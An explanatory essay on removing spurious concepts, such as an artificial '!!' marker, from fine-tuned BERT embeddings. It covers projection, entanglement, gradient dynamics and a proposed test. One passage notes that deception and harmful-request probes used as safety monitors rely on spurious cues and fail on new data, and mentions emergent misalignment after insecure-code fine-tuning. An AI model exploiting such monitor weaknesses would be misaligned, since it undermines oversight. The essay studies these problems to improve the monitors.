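# Removing spurious concepts from the sentence embeddings of fine-tuned language models

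## Sentence embeddings, spurious concepts and how removal is tested

Concept removal means deleting one kind of information from a neural network's vectors while keeping the rest. It can be used to stop a classifier from relying on a *spurious concept*, a property that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. Suppose the training photographs show cows on grass and penguins on snow. A network can classify most of them correctly from the background alone, but it will then label a penguin on grass as a cow. The property the network is meant to predict, here the animal, is the *main-task concept*.

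In a language model, removal methods edit the *sentence embedding*, a list of numbers that the model computes for a whole text. After fine-tuning on data with a misleading correlation, this embedding tends to encode both the concept the model is meant to learn and the spurious one, and a removal method has to take out the spurious concept without damaging the other. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, compared several removal methods on images and text. Their method beat the older ones on images but only matched the best of them on text. They suspected that fine-tuning had made the two concepts overlap in the embedding.

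### From a sentence pair to one vector

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) described BERT, the language model that most of these text experiments use. In pre-training, BERT learns to predict words hidden from it, using the context on both sides. In *fine-tuning*, training continues on labelled examples of a single task and adjusts all of the model's parameters, about 110 million in the base version.

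BERT splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and puts a classification token, [CLS], in front of them. If the input is a pair of sentences, it also puts a separator token between them. Twelve layers then turn each token into a vector of 768 numbers, which can include information from every other token. The final vector of the [CLS] token, z, serves as the embedding of the whole input. Some other models average the vectors of all tokens instead.

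Fine-tuning adds one new part, a linear layer. It multiplies z by a matrix of weights to get a score for each label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With two labels, the sign of a single weighted sum, wᵀz + b, determines the predicted label. The classifier can therefore use only information in z that a weighted sum can pick up.

Devlin and colleagues note that the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning, because pre-training used it only to predict whether one sentence follows another. Much of what z contains therefore comes from fine-tuning on data that already contains the misleading correlation.

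### The running example: contradiction and "!!"

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built MultiNLI, a collection of 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. They showed crowdworkers a sentence, the *premise*, and asked them to write three new sentences, the *hypotheses*. Given the premise, one had to be definitely correct (labelled entailment), one possibly correct (neutral) and one definitely incorrect (contradiction).

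Holstege and colleagues merged the first two labels, so BERT only has to predict whether the hypothesis contradicts the premise (y_mt = 1) or not (y_mt = 0). They also made some hypotheses end in two exclamation marks. The presence of "!!" is the spurious concept (y_sp = 1), and it tends to accompany contradiction in the training data.

An artificial marker has no bearing on meaning, unlike negation, which is a natural shortcut in MultiNLI. Crowdworkers who need a false sentence often negate the premise, so words like "never" and "nobody" are correlated with contradiction. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, drew this distinction with two quantities. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the label would change if the feature were replaced in an example that has it. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature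 to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. If a premise says that a differential compounds to a large sum, and the hypothesis says that it will not grow, removing "not" removes the contradiction. Even a perfect reader would need the negation to label this pair correctly. Negation therefore scores high on necessity, though it scores low on sufficiency.

"!!" scores low on both, which is why Joshi and colleagues used it. They tied it to the neutral label. A quarter of their examples had the marks, and 90% of those were neutral. Holstege and colleagues tied it to contradiction instead. The marker is useful because no pair needs it to be classified correctly, so removing it perfectly would take away nothing the classifier needs. But it is an unusually clean case, so success on "!!" would not guarantee success on negation.

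Two binary labels give four groups, and Holstege and colleagues supply a pair for each. Their printed table swaps the "!!" labels of the first two pairs, which the version below corrects.

| Contradiction? | "!!"? | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (y_mt = 0) | No (y_sp = 0) | One of our number will carry out your instructions minutely. | A member of my team will execute your orders with immense precision. |
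| No (y_mt = 0) | Yes (y_sp = 1) | Conceptually cream skimming has two basic dimensions - product and geography. | Product and geography are what make cream skimming work!! |
| Yes (y_mt = 1) | No (y_sp = 0) | Fun for adults and children. | Fun for only children. |
| Yes (y_mt = 1) | Yes (y_sp = 1) | This analysis pooled estimates from these two studies [and linked bronchitis to particulate matter, PM]. | The analysis proves that there is no link between PM and bronchitis!! |

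The two labels agree in the first and last rows, which are the *aligned* groups, and disagree in the middle rows, which are the *conflicting* groups. The *training correlation*, p, is the share of training examples in which the labels agree. At p = 0.5 the marks carry no information about contradiction, and at p = 1 they would predict it perfectly. Holstege and colleagues varied p from 0.5 to 0.9 on this dataset. They trained on 50,000 pairs, half of them contradictions, so at p = 0.9 there are 45,000 aligned examples and 2,500 in each conflicting group.

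### Why the test set is balanced

*Standard training* minimises the average loss over the training examples and makes no correction for the spurious concept. (Papers call it ERM, for empirical risk minimisation.) Here is how BERT came out of it at p = 0.9, in the experiments of Holstege and colleagues, with the weight that each group would have in two different test sets:

| Group | Accuracy | Share of a test set with p = 0.9 | Share of a test set with p = 0.5 |
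|---|---|---|---|
| No contradiction, no "!!" | 97.1% | 45% | 25% |
| No contradiction, "!!" | 51.8% | 5% | 25% |
| Contradiction, no "!!" | 52.1% | 5% | 25% |
| Contradiction, "!!" | 96.1% | 45% | 25% |
| **Average accuracy** | | **92.1%** | **74.3%** |

Both columns show the same classifier. It would score 92% on a test set that resembled the training data, which would hide that it does little better than chance on conflicting examples. A classifier that ignored the sentences and only checked for "!!" would score 90% on the first test set and 50% on the second. Holstege and colleagues therefore test at p = 0.5, where all four groups count equally.

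They also report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. For the classifier above it is 49.7%, slightly below every figure in the table, because they take the lowest group accuracy in each of five runs and then average those five values.

Studies that use MultiNLI usually also use two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. Waterbirds consists of photographed birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Its main-task concept is bird type (waterbird or landbird), and its spurious concept is background (water or land). CelebA consists of celebrity photographs. Its main-task concept is hair colour (blond or not), and its spurious concept is sex.

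Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, constructed Waterbirds and found large gaps between average and worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. For MultiNLI, they used negation words as the spurious concept and kept the three original labels. Standard training gave average accuracies of 97.3% on Waterbirds, 94.8% on CelebA and 82.5% on MultiNLI, but worst-group accuracies of only 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7%. The same models had at least 99.9% accuracy in every group on the training data, so the gaps did not appear there. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still evaluates on all three datasets and uses worst-group accuracy as its primary metric.

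A single p cannot describe the correlation in the original versions. According to *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), 98% of the birds on land backgrounds in the Waterbirds training set are landbirds, while 85% of those on water backgrounds are waterbirds. In CelebA, 98% of the men and 76% of the women are not blond. Holstege and colleagues therefore drew new samples from each dataset so that the same p describes the correlation in both directions.

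To test a removal method on text, they fine-tune BERT at a given p, freeze it, and compute the [CLS] embedding of every pair. They reduce the embeddings from 768 to 100 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. They then apply the removal method, fit a new linear classifier for contradiction on the edited embeddings, and score it on the balanced test set.

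Two opposite errors can lower that score. In *under-removal*, part of the spurious concept remains and the new classifier keeps using it. In *over-removal*, main-task information is lost along with the spurious concept. A low average does not show which error occurred, so the accuracy of each group matters too.

Even when the test set is balanced, the validation data may not be. Holstege and colleagues chose learning rates and similar settings on validation data with the same correlation as the training data, as a practitioner without balanced data would have to. This carries a risk, because *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that picking models by plain validation accuracy produced classifiers that relied heavily on the shortcut and did poorly on minority groups.

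### Probes, subspaces and projection

Deleting a concept from z requires finding it first, usually with a *probe*, a classifier trained on a model's embeddings to predict some property. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its limitations. A probe for "!!" can be a logistic regression that estimates the probability of y_sp = 1 from wᵀz + b, a weighted sum of the frozen embedding's entries plus a constant. If the probe does better than always guessing the more common answer, z contains information about "!!", though the contradiction classifier may not use it.

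The weights w also form a vector in the same space as z. Dividing w by its length gives a unit vector v, the direction along which the probe separates texts with "!!" from texts without. A concept may take up more than one direction, so the general notion is a *concept subspace*. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) describes this as the span of a set of basis vectors, which is all the vectors you can get by adding multiples of them.

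Suppose we know the spurious subspace and have k perpendicular unit vectors that span it. Put them side by side as the columns of a matrix V. Then the edit is

z → (I − VVᵀ)z,

where I is the identity matrix. Reading from the right, Vᵀz measures how far z extends along each spurious direction, VVᵀz rebuilds that part of z as a vector, and the subtraction takes it away. This is an *orthogonal projection*. Among all vectors with no component in the spurious subspace, it picks the one closest to z, as Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) explain in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*. In that sense it changes the embedding as little as possible, and applying it a second time changes nothing further.

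In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate of z encodes contradiction and the second encodes "!!". A contradicting pair has the embedding (2, 3) with the marks and (2, −3) without them. The spurious direction is v = (0, 1), so the projection sets the second coordinate to zero and sends both points to (2, 0). No classifier can then tell them apart, and the first coordinate is unchanged.

Suppose the probe gets the direction somewhat wrong and returns v = (0.6, 0.8). For the first point, vᵀz = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. Subtracting 3.6v leaves (−0.16, 0.12), which retains almost no evidence of contradiction. The second point ends up at (2.72, −2.04). The two pairs differ only in "!!", but they still land far apart, and the first no longer looks like a contradiction. The tilted direction has caused both over-removal and under-removal. The projection is trivial to compute, but estimating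 V is hard.

### The linear subspace hypothesis

All of this assumes that there is a subspace to find. The idea goes back to word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, took the differences between ten pairs such as "she" and "he", extracted their main common direction, and found that it largely captured gender. The differences were not parallel, though, and Bolukbasi and colleagues allowed that the gender subspace could have more than one dimension. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, named the assumption behind this procedure the *linear subspace hypothesis*. In its general form, it states that a linear subspace of the embedding space contains the information about a concept.

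Holstege and colleagues explicitly assume it for both the main-task concept and the spurious one. They also assume that z has distinct parts that determine the two labels, but stress that this may not hold in practice, since training may have mixed the features or dropped some of them.

The linear assumption is closely related to the claim that networks represent features as directions, which Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) review in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The strong version, that all features work this way, has known counterexamples, since some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral. The weak version, that some features are linear, has plenty of support but is hard to falsify, and evidence for one feature in one model does not carry over to others. Lee and colleagues also observe that a large share of papers take the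 hypothesis for granted to justify linear tools.

A partial defence here is that the layer that predicts contradiction is itself linear, so it cannot use information about a binary spurious concept that is present only in non-linear form. A circle in the embedding would matter much more to a method that had to hide the concept from every possible classifier.

### Why edit the embedding at all

One could delete "!!" from the text, but few spurious concepts are this easy to remove. Taking the background out of photographs, or the negation out of sentences without changing their meaning, requires making thousands of new examples.

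*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) edits suspect patterns out of text to test whether a classifier relies on them. One language model rewrites an example to remove the pattern, a program checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the meaning has survived. Failed rewrites are retried up to a limit. The edits provide evidence of what the classifier uses, which a correlation in the data cannot. In MultiNLI, for example, the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" occurs, but that alone does not show whether a given model depends on the word. Of ten suspect patterns, the edits confirmed nine as shortcuts for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a related model. Editing an embedding takes far less computation, only one matrix multiplication per text, and leaves the language model unchanged.

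Removing concepts matters beyond benchmark scores, because a developer who could delete a concept cleanly would have some control over what a model's decisions depend on. Probes used as safety monitors need this control too. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) is motivated by the problem that deception probes appear to learn spurious correlations, which makes them unreliable on new kinds of data. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. These probes seem to rely on alarming words much as the contradiction classifier relies on "!!".

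Fine-tuning can also spread a shortcut beyond its task. A coding model fine-tuned on insecure code may start giving misaligned answers to general questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains this effect as shortcut learning of a hidden factor that correlates with the task. Some removal methods need labels for the spurious concept, which limits them in practice. Labelling sentences for "!!" is easy, but nobody had labelled the data for emergent misalignment beforehand because it came as a surprise.

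## How fine-tuning mixes the two concepts in one embedding

The overlap that Holstege and colleagues suspected in the fine-tuned [CLS] embedding is usually called *entanglement*. However, researchers use this word for three different situations, and only some of them limit what a removal method can achieve.

### Three meanings of entanglement

An embedding can keep two concepts separate even when their labels are correlated in the data. At p = 0.9, nine in ten texts with "!!" are contradictions, regardless of the model. Holstege and colleagues built artificial data with correlated labels, using vectors with 20 coordinates. The first coordinate determines the spurious label, the second determines the main-task label, and the two are correlated. Their directions are perpendicular, so you can delete the first coordinate without changing the second. Finding the right direction is hard, though,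 because a probe trained on correlated data uses both coordinates.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) defines two feature directions as entangled if they are not perpendicular, because moving an embedding along one then also changes the other feature. In word embeddings, for example, subtracting "man" from "doctor" and adding "woman" gives roughly "nurse", so changing the gender also changes the occupation.

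Directions can overlap even when the labels are uncorrelated. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions must let some of their directions overlap, even if the features are independent. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) discusses this effect, called *superposition*, and uses the Welch bound to calculate the minimum overlap. For 10,000 features in BERT's 768 dimensions, the bound requires only that some pair of directions have a cosine of at least 0.035, so even that pair could be almost perpendicular. Superposition can produce more overlap than this minimum.

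Some overlap may be correct. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) suggests that directions may line up because the concepts are related in meaning, in which case separating them would distort both. This explanation is plausible for negation and contradiction, but not for "!!".

Finally, concepts can mix non-linearly. Suppose the embedding has just two coordinates, s and the product a·s, where a is +1 for a contradiction and −1 otherwise, and s is +1 with the marks and −1 without. Multiplying the coordinates recovers a, but no weighted sum of them does. If we delete s, we can't tell from the remaining product whether the example is a contradiction. But fine-tuning is unlikely to produce such an embedding, because the linear output layer could not predict the main-task label from it and the loss would stay high.

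From here on, entanglement means that the two concepts overlap in the embedding, so removing one also removes or alters the other. Correlation between their labels may cause entanglement, but it is a property of the data, not of the embedding.

### One shared direction, or two

The worst case is easy to write down. Suppose that both concepts lie on one direction, given by a unit vector u:

z = (a + βs)u.

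Now let a be any number. Its sign shows whether the pair is a contradiction, and its size shows how strong the evidence is. As before, s is +1 with the marks and −1 without, and β is the weight of the marks. Apply any projection P:

Pz = (a + βs)Pu.

Applying P removes both concepts if Pu is zero and otherwise keeps them in the same proportion as before. No P or other linear edit can separate them, because the embedding contains only the single number a + βs.

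With β = 0.5, a clear contradiction (a = 1) scores 1.5 with the marks and 0.5 without them, so a classifier with its threshold at zero gets it right either way. A subtle contradiction (a = 0.3) scores 0.8 with the marks but −0.2 without them, so the classifier gets it wrong when the marks are missing. The marks cause errors only in the conflicting groups, when the evidence is weaker than β. BERT's errors at p = 0.9 fit this pattern, with about 52% accuracy in the conflicting groups and over 96% in the aligned ones. But a classifier that put weight on a separate direction for "!!" would make the same errors, so we can't determine from group accuracies whether the concepts overlap.

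Now let a second direction v, perpendicular to u, carry the marks as well:

z = (a + βs)u + γsv.

This changes a great deal. A classifier with the weights w = u − (β/γ)v computes

w·z = a + βs − βs = a,

so it reads contradiction alone. Projection works too, if it deletes the right direction. Adding the marks to a text moves z along d = βu + γv. If we project out d, the marks vanish completely and contradiction survives with its strength multiplied by sin θ, where θ is the angle between u and d. This factor equals γ/√(β² + γ²).

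If β and γ are both 0.5, the angle is 45° and 71% of the signal remains. If γ is only 0.05, 10% remains. A new classifier could scale up the remaining signal, but it would also scale up the unrelated variation in the embedding, making its predictions less reliable. Entanglement is therefore a matter of degree, and the angle roughly indicates how much removing the spurious concept would weaken the signal.

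The best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best one to delete. Only the marks change the embedding along v, so a good probe for "!!" will rely mostly on v. But deleting v brings back the first equation, in which βs is still mixed with a.

If the second direction carries contradiction instead, so that z = (a + βs)u + γav, the remedy is simpler because the marks appear only along u. Deleting u removes them and leaves γav, which depends only on contradiction.

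### Where the gradient pushes the embedding

Why would two concepts with nothing in common end up on the same direction? A short derivation suggests an answer. Write q = w·z + b for the classifier's score and σ(q) for the probability of contradiction that it predicts, where σ is the logistic function. (With BERT's two-label softmax layer, w is the difference between the weight vectors of the two labels.) The loss for one example is

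L = −y_mt log σ(q) − (1 − y_mt) log(1 − σ(q)).

The derivative of σ(q) is σ(q)(1 − σ(q)), so

dL/dq = −y_mt(1 − σ(q)) + (1 − y_mt)σ(q) = σ(q) − y_mt.

The score depends on z only through w·z, whose gradient is w. By the chain rule,

∇_z L = (σ(w·z + b) − y_mt)w.

The bracket is a single number, the prediction error, so whatever the text contains, the loss can only push its embedding forwards or backwards along w. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.6 that a pair is a contradiction, gradient descent moves z by 0.4w times the learning rate when the pair is a contradiction, and by −0.6w times the learning rate when it is not.

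Early in fine-tuning, the classifier predicts about 0.5 for every text. At p = 0.9, the average push is therefore (0.9 − 0.5)w = 0.4w for texts with "!!" and −0.4w for texts without it. The average push is 0.5w for contradictions and −0.5w for non-contradictions. The push for "!!" is thus in the same direction as the push for the main-task concept and 80% as large. It is 20% as large at p = 0.6 and zero at p = 0.5.

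The marks are also much easier to detect than a contradiction, so BERT can probably respond to this push sooner. Later, the errors on conflicting examples push the other way. The average push on marked texts reaches zero when their mean predicted probability is 0.9, whether BERT compares the sentences or checks for the marks.

This explains why any feature that predicts the label tends to acquire a component along w. It falls short of proving that the two concepts merge, because training adjusts the model's parameters and moves embeddings only indirectly. Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, worked out how an embedding moves as a result. For a binary task with a linear output layer, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η on N examples changes the embedding of text j by approximately

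(η/N) Σₙ K(j, n) w (yₙ − σₙ),

where yₙ is the main-task label of text n and σₙ its predicted probability. The matrix K(j, n) describes how an update made for text n affects the embedding of text j. If the network below the output layer is linear, K is just a number times the identity matrix, and every embedding moves exactly along w. In BERT, K can turn the push into other directions. It is presumably also larger for pairs of similar texts, which would let a push on one text with "!!" carry over to others.

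The direction w also changes during training. Fine-tuning usually starts with random weights in the output layer, and Ren and colleagues found that in that case the embeddings initially move in inconsistent directions. When they trained the output layer alone before fine-tuning the rest, the initial errors were smaller and the embeddings moved less. They also swapped output layers between networks that had received different amounts of this output-layer training before fine-tuning. Output layers from other runs did not fit the networks that had received little or none, which suggests that those networks' embeddings had changed substantially.

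A push along w also deletes nothing perpendicular to w. If pre-trained BERT already has a direction that encodes punctuation, fine-tuning can encode punctuation along w as well and leave the old direction in place. The derivation therefore supports the equation with two directions, where β grows during fine-tuning and γ is left over from pre-training. If γ were small, removal would be difficult but still possible.

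Another problem with this explanation of the poor results on text is that the gradient has the same form for images. Holstege and colleagues also fine-tuned the image network for Waterbirds and CelebA, and its last layer is linear too. Something else would have to make the overlap worse in BERT, perhaps that the [CLS] vector has so little useful structure before fine-tuning.

### Neural collapse as the limiting case

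If training continues long enough, the pressure along w can leave a very simple geometry. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) documented this in deep classifiers. As training went on, the embeddings within each class became less varied, and the classifier's weight vectors approached the class means. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists four properties of the final state, called *neural collapse*:

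- All embeddings of a class converge to the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall average, have equal lengths and equal angles between them.
- The classifier's weight vectors line up with the class means.
- The classifier picks the class with the nearest mean.

With two classes, equal lengths and angles mean two opposite points. All embeddings then lie on a line parallel to w, and a contradiction with "!!" has the same embedding as one without. The marks would no longer have a direction of their own. At p = 0.9, a probe could still predict them with 90% accuracy from the main-task label alone, but removing the probe's direction would also remove the information about contradiction.

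Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to get this far, since it often lasts only three to five passes through the data. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) notes that neural collapse describes the global minimum of the loss on balanced classes, but that networks have trouble reaching it in practice. A spurious concept may add to the difficulty. *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that when networks train on biased datasets, shortcut learning produces a biased feature space early on, which does not collapse and is hard to reverse. This matches the case where β is not zero, in which the marked and unmarked members of a class stay apart.

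### What happens to BERT's vectors

Holstege and colleagues say their conjecture is in line with *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022), but that study supports it only weakly. Dalvi and colleagues fed news sentences to pre-trained BERT and grouped the vectors of about 210,000 words in context into 1,000 clusters per layer. Annotators examined 279 clusters from the final layer and found 243 meaningful.

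Many clusters of BERT's word vectors combined several properties, such as adjectives that were also hyphenated. One mixed female family roles with jobs such as "housekeeper" and "nanny", even where the sentence did not reveal anybody's sex. But Dalvi and colleagues studied word vectors in a model without fine-tuning, and did not look at how the [CLS] vector represents a task label and a shortcut. If anything, the cluster of family roles and jobs suggests that some overlap exists before fine-tuning.

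*On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) applied the same kind of clustering before and after fine-tuning. It used BERT and the related models XLM-RoBERTa and ALBERT on sentiment, hate speech and MultiNLI, with 600 clusters per layer. After fine-tuning, the lower layers kept many of their original clusters, while the top layers kept almost none.

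In the sentiment models, many top-layer clusters came to consist of words that had appeared only in positive sentences, or only in negative ones. Putting one word from a strongly polarised cluster in front of a sentence flipped BERT's sentiment prediction 41% to 45% of the time. These results roughly fit the gradient argument that words that occur with a label move towards that label's side of the space, whether or not they express it.

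In MultiNLI, however, the clusters did not come to match the labels. Durrani and colleagues suggest that this is because contradiction depends on the relation between two sentences, which clusters of single words cannot capture. Their explanation is reasonable, but the evidence is still missing for the task on which Holstege and colleagues based their conjecture. The clusters might have matched the labels if the data had contained "!!", since a marker that predicts the label by itself works more like a sentiment word.

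Fine-tuning for one task can also change how well the embedding represents another. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, fine-tuned five sizes of BERT on five tasks. They divided the embeddings into non-overlapping clusters, each containing only one label. When BERT-base was fine-tuned to sort questions into 50 categories using the [CLS] vector, the number of clusters fell from 162 to 51, almost one per category.

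On the other tasks, the base version's embeddings were already linearly separable, but fine-tuning still pushed the labels further apart. Zhou and Srikumar found this surprising because the extra separation was not necessary for classification. A possible explanation is that σ(q) never quite reaches 0 or 1, so the gradient keeps pushing even correctly classified examples slightly along w.

They then tested what fine-tuning on one task did to the labels of another, the function of a preposition:

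| BERT fine-tuned on | Labels whose nearest neighbour moved away | Labels whose nearest neighbour moved closer | Average change in distance | Probe accuracy for preposition function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | – | 87.75% |
| Preposition function | 40 | 0 | +5.29 | 89.58% |
| Preposition role, a similar task | 27 | 13 | +1.02 | 88.53% |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0 | 40 | −1.68 | 83.24% |

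Part-of-speech tagging puts all prepositions in one class, so it pulls together the words that the other task has to separate. The "!!" concept at p = 0.9 is like the similar task because its labels mostly agree with the main-task labels. By analogy, learning to detect contradiction should move texts with "!!" away from texts without it. However, Zhou and Srikumar did not test a spurious concept, and they measured distances, which are not enough to tell whether two concepts share a direction.

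They also found that, even in the higher layers, the distances between labels after fine-tuning had a correlation of more than 0.5 with the original distances, which counts against a complete merger. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues likewise found in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) that fine-tuning mainly affects BERT's top layers and does not wipe out its linguistic knowledge. They found the changes for MultiNLI to be fairly shallow. If so, an original direction for punctuation could well survive fine-tuning.

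### Words that take on the meaning of the label

The most direct evidence of overlap comes from Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on Amazon reviews filtered so that every review with the word "book" was positive and every one with "movie" was negative. Before fine-tuning, the words with embeddings closest to "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterwards they included "flawed" and "disappointing", and "book" ended up near "perfect" and "benefited".

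Chew and colleagues measured this with a second RoBERTa model, fine-tuned on unbiased reviews. They used it to rate the sentiment of a word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after the first model was fine-tuned, and called the average change the word's *spurious score*. "Movie" scored 67.4 after training on the biased reviews and 0.09 after training on unbiased ones. "Film", which they had not tied to a label, scored 0.03 in both cases. So the shift did not spread from the word that predicted the label to its near-synonym.

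In the earlier notation, "movie" has acquired a large βs on the sentiment direction. Accuracies help show whether the word has also kept a direction of its own. On unbiased reviews containing one of the two words, the biased model was right only 53.3% of the time. When Chew and colleagues refitted just its last layer on unbiased data, accuracy rose to 88.9%. A model fine-tuned on unbiased data from the start reached 95.6%.

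A linear layer could therefore repair most of the damage, which would have been impossible if both concepts had lain on a single direction. The remaining gap of 6.7 points may come from overlap between the concepts or from weaker sentiment features, because the biased model could classify many training reviews without them.

This may not apply to "!!" for two reasons. Chew and colleagues embedded each word alone and averaged the token vectors, so they did not measure how the [CLS] vector of a whole text represents the word. Their main experiment also had no conflicting examples. But when they repeated the analysis with weaker correlations of 0.8 and 0.9, plots of the embeddings showed the same drift, though it was less pronounced at 0.8.

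Other work finds the two concepts in different parts of a network. In *Complexity Matters* (2024), small networks trained on logical puzzles developed one group of neurons for the spurious feature and another for the real one. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted actors' names as shortcuts in film reviews and traced their effect to particular attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Disabling those heads greatly reduced the names' influence and otherwise did little damage.

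*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* also found that the model in effect predicts a label before it has processed the whole review. The separation is compatible with overlap, because separate heads could compute the shortcut and the sentiment and then both add their results to the final embedding along w. A method that edits only the final embedding would act too late to use the separation.

### Larger models

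BERT is small and old by current standards, and recent studies of larger models use different measurements. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) clustered final-layer representations for sentiment and counted the clusters that contained only positive or only negative sentences. These made up 78% of the clusters in BERT, 95% in RoBERTa and 67% in Llama2-chat. Llama2-chat is the largest of the three, but three models are too few to show whether size explains its lower percentage.

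Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fully fine-tuned four models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters on sentiment, translation and question answering. Smaller models changed more. Llama-3.2-1B scored about 7 to 10 on the study's measure of change in attention patterns, while Llama-2-7B scored between 0 and 1. If larger models change less, their concepts may overlap less. But Li and colleagues also found that the layers that changed most were generally not the ones that mattered most for the task, so the amount of change is a poor guide to its importance.

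Overall similarity can also mislead. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 MultiNLI examples and compared its internal vectors before and after. In layer 22 of 26, their cosine similarity was 0.960. Chopra then ran the same vectors through a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a vector into a small number of features from a large learned dictionary. The similarity between these features was only 0.557. The autoencoder may account for part of this drop because it was fitted to the original model and describes the fine-tuned one less well.

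Chopra also looked for the main directions in which the vectors had moved. In layer 22, the direction that most disrupted the features accounted for 32.6% of the variation in this movement. That is a large share for one direction out of 1,152, but the other directions account for the remaining two thirds. Gemma produces text and has no two-label output layer, so we should not expect all of its changes to follow a single w.

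*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) gives another reason for caution about applying the picture of neural collapse here. It describes the effect of supervised fine-tuning on representations as "entropy-seeking" and that of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as "compression-seeking".

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that standard fine-tuning sharpens geometry that the model already has for a task. But inserting the sharpened representations into the original model did not reproduce the gain in performance. The later layers evidently have to change too, so the geometry of one layer explains only part of the gain.

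*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, which covers models of up to 32 billion parameters, comes closest to measuring a shortcut in a large model. Like the gradient argument, it starts from the idea that an update mixes what the task needs with what merely accompanies it. But when the paper decomposes the change in the model's weights, one component stands out clearly from the rest, and the paper identifies it with the spurious factor. If that is correct, the shortcut would have a largely separate direction.

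The comparison with "!!" is loose. The spurious factor there was a persona, such as that of a malicious programmer, which affected every training example in the same way, whereas the marks vary from text to text. That paper also assumes that each update is the sum of a spurious part and a task part, and that the spurious part dominates, so the spurious part is bound to stand out under those assumptions.

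### How to test the overlap conjecture

Holstege and colleagues introduce the original conjecture with "We suspect" and do not report any measurement of overlap in the [CLS] embedding. They infer the overlap because their method, which looks for perpendicular subspaces, lost its advantage on text. The conjecture is also consistent with another of their results. When they fine-tuned BERT only on pairs without "!!", so that it could not learn to link the marks to the label, their method removed the marks without reducing accuracy. But noise in estimating the subspaces could also reduce the method's advantage, and they suspect that such noise explains some of its losses on images.

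The marks make a direct test fairly easy. One can fine-tune BERT at several values of p between 0.5 and 0.9, keep the pre-trained model for comparison, and embed each of a set of new sentence pairs twice, with and without "!!". The difference between the two embeddings is the shift the marks cause, and the average difference estimates the direction d. One can then estimate the contradiction direction m by subtracting the mean embedding of the non-contradictions from that of the contradictions, using only pairs without the marks, and compute the cosine between d and m.

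This has the advantage of not using a probe to find the marks. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that probes often predict a concept accurately while relying heavily on features that only correlate with it. A probe trained at p = 0.9 could therefore make the directions look entangled even if only the labels are correlated.

The conjecture predicts that the cosine between d and m will be small in the pre-trained model and at p = 0.5, and will rise as p increases. To judge what is small, one could add a control marker, such as "...", to half of the hypotheses regardless of label. If d and m already overlap strongly before fine-tuning, fine-tuning did not cause the overlap. If the cosine stays near the control's even at p = 0.9, the conjecture is wrong, at least for average directions.

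A cosine alone would not show how much removal reduces accuracy, because rescaling the embedding's coordinates changes angles without changing what a linear classifier can detect. Two further checks would help. The first is to delete d, refit the contradiction classifier on balanced data, and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from deleting the control marker's direction. The second is to delete m and test whether a probe trained on balanced data can still detect the marks. If it can, the embedding also encodes the marks in a second direction, and γ is not zero.

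Both checks should use the full 768 dimensions as well as the 100 that Holstege and colleagues kept. Their reduction keeps the directions of greatest variation, so it might discard a weak second direction and make partial overlap worse.

For larger models, *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) offers two measures based on sparse autoencoders. It takes the five features most associated with each of two concepts, then calculates what share of these features the concepts have in common and how closely the features' directions align. Two concepts can share no features and still score high on alignment, which is what we would expect if separate mechanisms write to the same direction.

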